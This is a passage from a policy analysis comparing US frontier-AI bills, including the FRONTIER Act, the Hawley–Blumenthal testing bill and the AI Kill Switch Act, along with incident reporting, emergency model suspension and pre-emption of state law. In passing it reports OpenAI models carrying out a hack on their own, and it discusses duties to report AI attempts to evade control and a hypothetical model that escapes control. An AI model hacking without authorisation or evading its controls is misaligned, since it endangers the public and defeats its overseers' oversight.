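| Which developers? | Those with frontier models; most duties start at $500 million in revenue | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations, in three tiers by revenue and AI spending | Those with systems above 10²⁶ operations | Those above thresholds that the Commerce Department would set |
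| What must they report? | Safety frameworks and model reports, to the public; serious incidents, to CAISI within 15 days | Similar documents; serious incidents, to the Commerce Department within 72 hours | Code, training data, model weights and other details, on request | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and attempts to evade control, within 7 days |
| Who tests or checks? | The developer and a licensed outside organisation | The developer and an outside auditor; for the largest developers, also a licensed assessor | The Department of Energy | No testing duty |
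| Who can stop a release? | No agency | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | No agency on the basis of test results, but developers outside the programme may not release | No agency |
| Main penalty | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million per violation per day | At least $1 million a day | Up to $2 million per violation per day |
| Does it displace state law? | Yes, laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Yes, on transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date | No | Not generally |
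| Stage in December 2026 | Never introduced as one bill; 11 parts cleared committee | In House committee; Trahan is rewriting it | In Senate committee since September 2025 | Introduced in the House, not passed |

The top tier of the FRONTIER Act covers developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years. The assessor must report on these developers at least every six months and judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Weighing benefits is an odd job for an auditor, because a safety specialist may be able to estimate how much a model would help someone make a virus but has no special insight into how many diseases it will cure.

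The middle tier requires both more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A well-funded laboratory with no product to sell would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. One possible example is the start-up SSI, which the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* values at $32 billion. SSI would still have to report serious incidents if it trained a large enough model.

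Moran's bill goes furthest in requiring developers to report near misses. Suppose a developer leaves a model's weights on an unprotected server for a week and nobody happens to find them. The developer would still have to report the lapse if a theft was reasonably likely and would have seriously threatened national security or public safety. To encourage honesty, the bill bars governments from using the reports to regulate or penalise the developer, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Aviation regulators have long offered similar protection to pilots who report safety problems.

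However, the bill requires a developer to report only what it knows or reasonably believes, and does not require it to investigate. Biden's order had the same weakness. Senator Mark Warner of Virginia also proposes better tracking of AI incidents in his *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026).

### A lawful way to stop a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It works as follows:

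1. **Provisional order.** The Secretary makes a preliminary decision, usually after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts at most 45 days.
2. **Hearing.** The developer has ten days to ask for one. The Secretary must then decide within 30 days, and has to show that the evidence supports the order.
3. **Final order.** The Secretary gives written reasons. This order lasts 90 days, and renewing it requires a new finding.

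Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could mean up to ten years in prison.

If the bill had been law in June 2026, Lutnick would have had to connect Fable to a real prospect of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That would have been difficult if the jailbreak revealed only minor, known flaws. But Anthropic's argument that weaker models could find the same flaws might not have helped much, because the bill excludes risks from public information only if people can get that information from a source other than a foundation model.

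Lutnick would also have had to send Congress the order within three days and state what Anthropic could do to get it lifted. Liccardo and his colleagues had to write to the department for this kind of information.

Court review would have improved less, because judges could hear only constitutional claims until the Secretary issued a final order. Lutnick lifted his controls after 18 days, well within the provisional period. A Secretary could still impose a badly justified ban for a few weeks and withdraw it before a court reviewed the evidence for it.

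The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is a valuable limit, but an official could try to avoid it by giving another reason for the restriction. Lutnick's letter, for example, cited military intelligence and emerging technology. The limit would also do little about informal pressure, such as the White House's request to OpenAI, because it makes unauthorised restrictions unenforceable and a request is already unenforceable.

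Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, have proposed giving a similar power to the Department of Homeland Security. Their AI Kill Switch Act would let the department order companies to shut down, suspend or slow models, and require the companies to maintain the technical ability to do so, according to *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026), on Lieu's website. They announced it in July, two days after the disclosure that OpenAI models had carried out a hack on their own. In *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*, also on his website, Lieu says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. Passing both bills as they stand would be unwise because two departments could give a developer conflicting orders about the same model.

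### Why an order cannot displace state law

Pre-emption occurs when federal law displaces state law. The Constitution makes itself, federal laws and treaties supreme over state law. It does not list executive orders, so a President who wants to override a state law has to rely on one of those three.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to reconsider the cases of certain Mexican prisoners, as an international court had required. Texas refused, and the Court held that the memorandum did not bind the state because neither Congress nor a treaty had given Bush the power to issue it.

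Trump tried to get around this limit with Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes two of the order's methods. Trump told the Attorney General to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and he made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme.

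The lawsuits still need a legal argument, such as a conflict with an existing federal law. Such a conflict is hard to find for SB 53 because no federal statute covers the same subject. But a lawsuit can be effective without a ruling. The Justice Department and xAI sued Colorado over a broader AI law, and the state replaced that law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. EPIC, a privacy group, said the replacement removed important safety and testing requirements.

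Trump also asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. Such a standard might well require developers to report some of the same things as Biden's order, which Trump had revoked as burdensome. The FCC would also have weak authority to set it, because Congress created the commission to regulate communications such as telephone and radio, not AI developers. In 2019 a federal appeals court struck down the FCC's blanket ban on state net neutrality rules because the commission lacked the authority to impose it.

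In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement that laws like Colorado's are "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement doesn't bind courts, so the commission would still have to persuade a judge.

Congress had also rejected a much stronger version of what Trump wanted. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court counted a similar rejection against President Truman, and a state defending its AI law would surely cite the Senate vote.

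Political pressure has been more effective than pre-emption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, proposed a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold and a 15-day deadline for incident reports. It cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's Republican leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the "unfixable" bill, which died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia told NPR, in *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), that the administration gave no detailed explanation.

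The administration seems to accept that it needs Congress. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told NPR that certainty for developers is "something only congress can provide". On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress recommendations for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override many state laws. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision to go through Congress but called the plan "largely an attempt to kill SB 53 and the RAISE Act" and objected that it offered no transparency requirements in return.

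### How much state law should Congress displace?

The draft Great American AI Act offered a federal framework on frontier safety, but it would have displaced any state law that specifically regulates how companies develop AI models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework on frontier safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because the pre-emption was so sweeping. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the draft. They feared that technology companies would use the pre-emption clause to get state laws struck down in court.

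The draft's supporters included two software industry groups, while the labour federation AFL-CIO and the consumer group Public Citizen criticised its pre-emption clause, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and set conditions on the AI they buy. Americans for Responsible Innovation responded to the bill in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

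Three problems stand out in the text:

- **The word "new".** California could argue that duties in force since January 2026 are not new. The sponsors clearly meant to displace them, since their own *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets.
- **The gap year.** The ban on state rules would start as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. For that year, neither California nor the federal government could require one.
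- **Smaller models.** States could apparently not require incident reports on any AI model, whereas the federal duty covers only models above 10²⁶ operations. A developer whose new model escaped its control might have to tell nobody if it had trained the model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

Trahan is now rewriting the clause. Her outline of 19 November proposes "floor preemption", under which a state law remains in force if it protects people more than the federal law does. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, it would override California's 15-day deadline, but a state could still require a report within 48 hours.

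Whole laws are harder to compare than deadlines. A state might cover models above 10²⁵ operations but give developers 15 days to report, making its law stricter in one respect and weaker in another. Congress could reduce the uncertainty by comparing each duty separately, but industry would still face different rules in different states, which it wanted pre-emption to prevent. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

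### Should government testing be compulsory?

Of the bills compared here, only Hawley and Blumenthal's would make developers submit their systems to government tests. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights if the Department of Energy asked, and could not release an advanced system unless they took part in the testing. The bill would set no pass mark, so a developer could release a model that did badly.

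In its paper *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), MIRI, a research institute that worries about human extinction from AI, calls the bill "an exciting step" because it would help the government keep up with a fast-changing field. The simplest argument for mandatory testing is that a voluntary programme only tests developers who agree to take part, and those who decline may be the ones most worth testing.

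Support for stronger rules is bipartisan. Hendrix cites a survey in which 65% of Americans, and 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for mandatory incident reports and the power to halt models that pose catastrophic risks. Even the companies that signed the White House accord were open to making its private audits a legal requirement.

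Opponents of state AI laws point to their cost. CCIA, a technology trade group, estimates that overriding these laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster AI adoption, so the figure depends heavily on that assumption. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general. Most of the 131 that CCIA counted as passed in 2025 have little to do with frontier models, so the estimate is very weak evidence of what testing a few powerful models would cost.

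A second objection is that large companies would benefit because they can afford to comply. This is a fair criticism of Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, which imposes the same duties and minimum fine on every developer above the compute threshold. The FRONTIER Act deals with it better by reserving its most expensive duties, including audits, for companies that have spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years.

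The third objection is that testing would help China catch up. Incident reports and audits shouldn't delay a release much, but the Hawley–Blumenthal bill might. It sets no time limit for the tests, and a developer could not release its model until it had handed over everything officials asked for. A fixed limit, such as the 30 days in Trump's June order, would remove most of this risk. China's filing system also makes developers wait, so American companies would not be the only ones facing compulsory review.

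Security is a harder problem, because one department could end up holding the weights of every leading model. Congress could require testing on the developer's own computers wherever possible, and allow transfers of weights only for classified tests that officials cannot run any other way.

### The next Congress

All these bills expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate. If Trump vetoed a bill, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

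Democrats also took full control of six more state governments, and Lau and colleagues think the states may again move faster than Congress. Fiefia, whose bill died in Utah's Senate, will join that chamber after beating a sitting Republican senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote.
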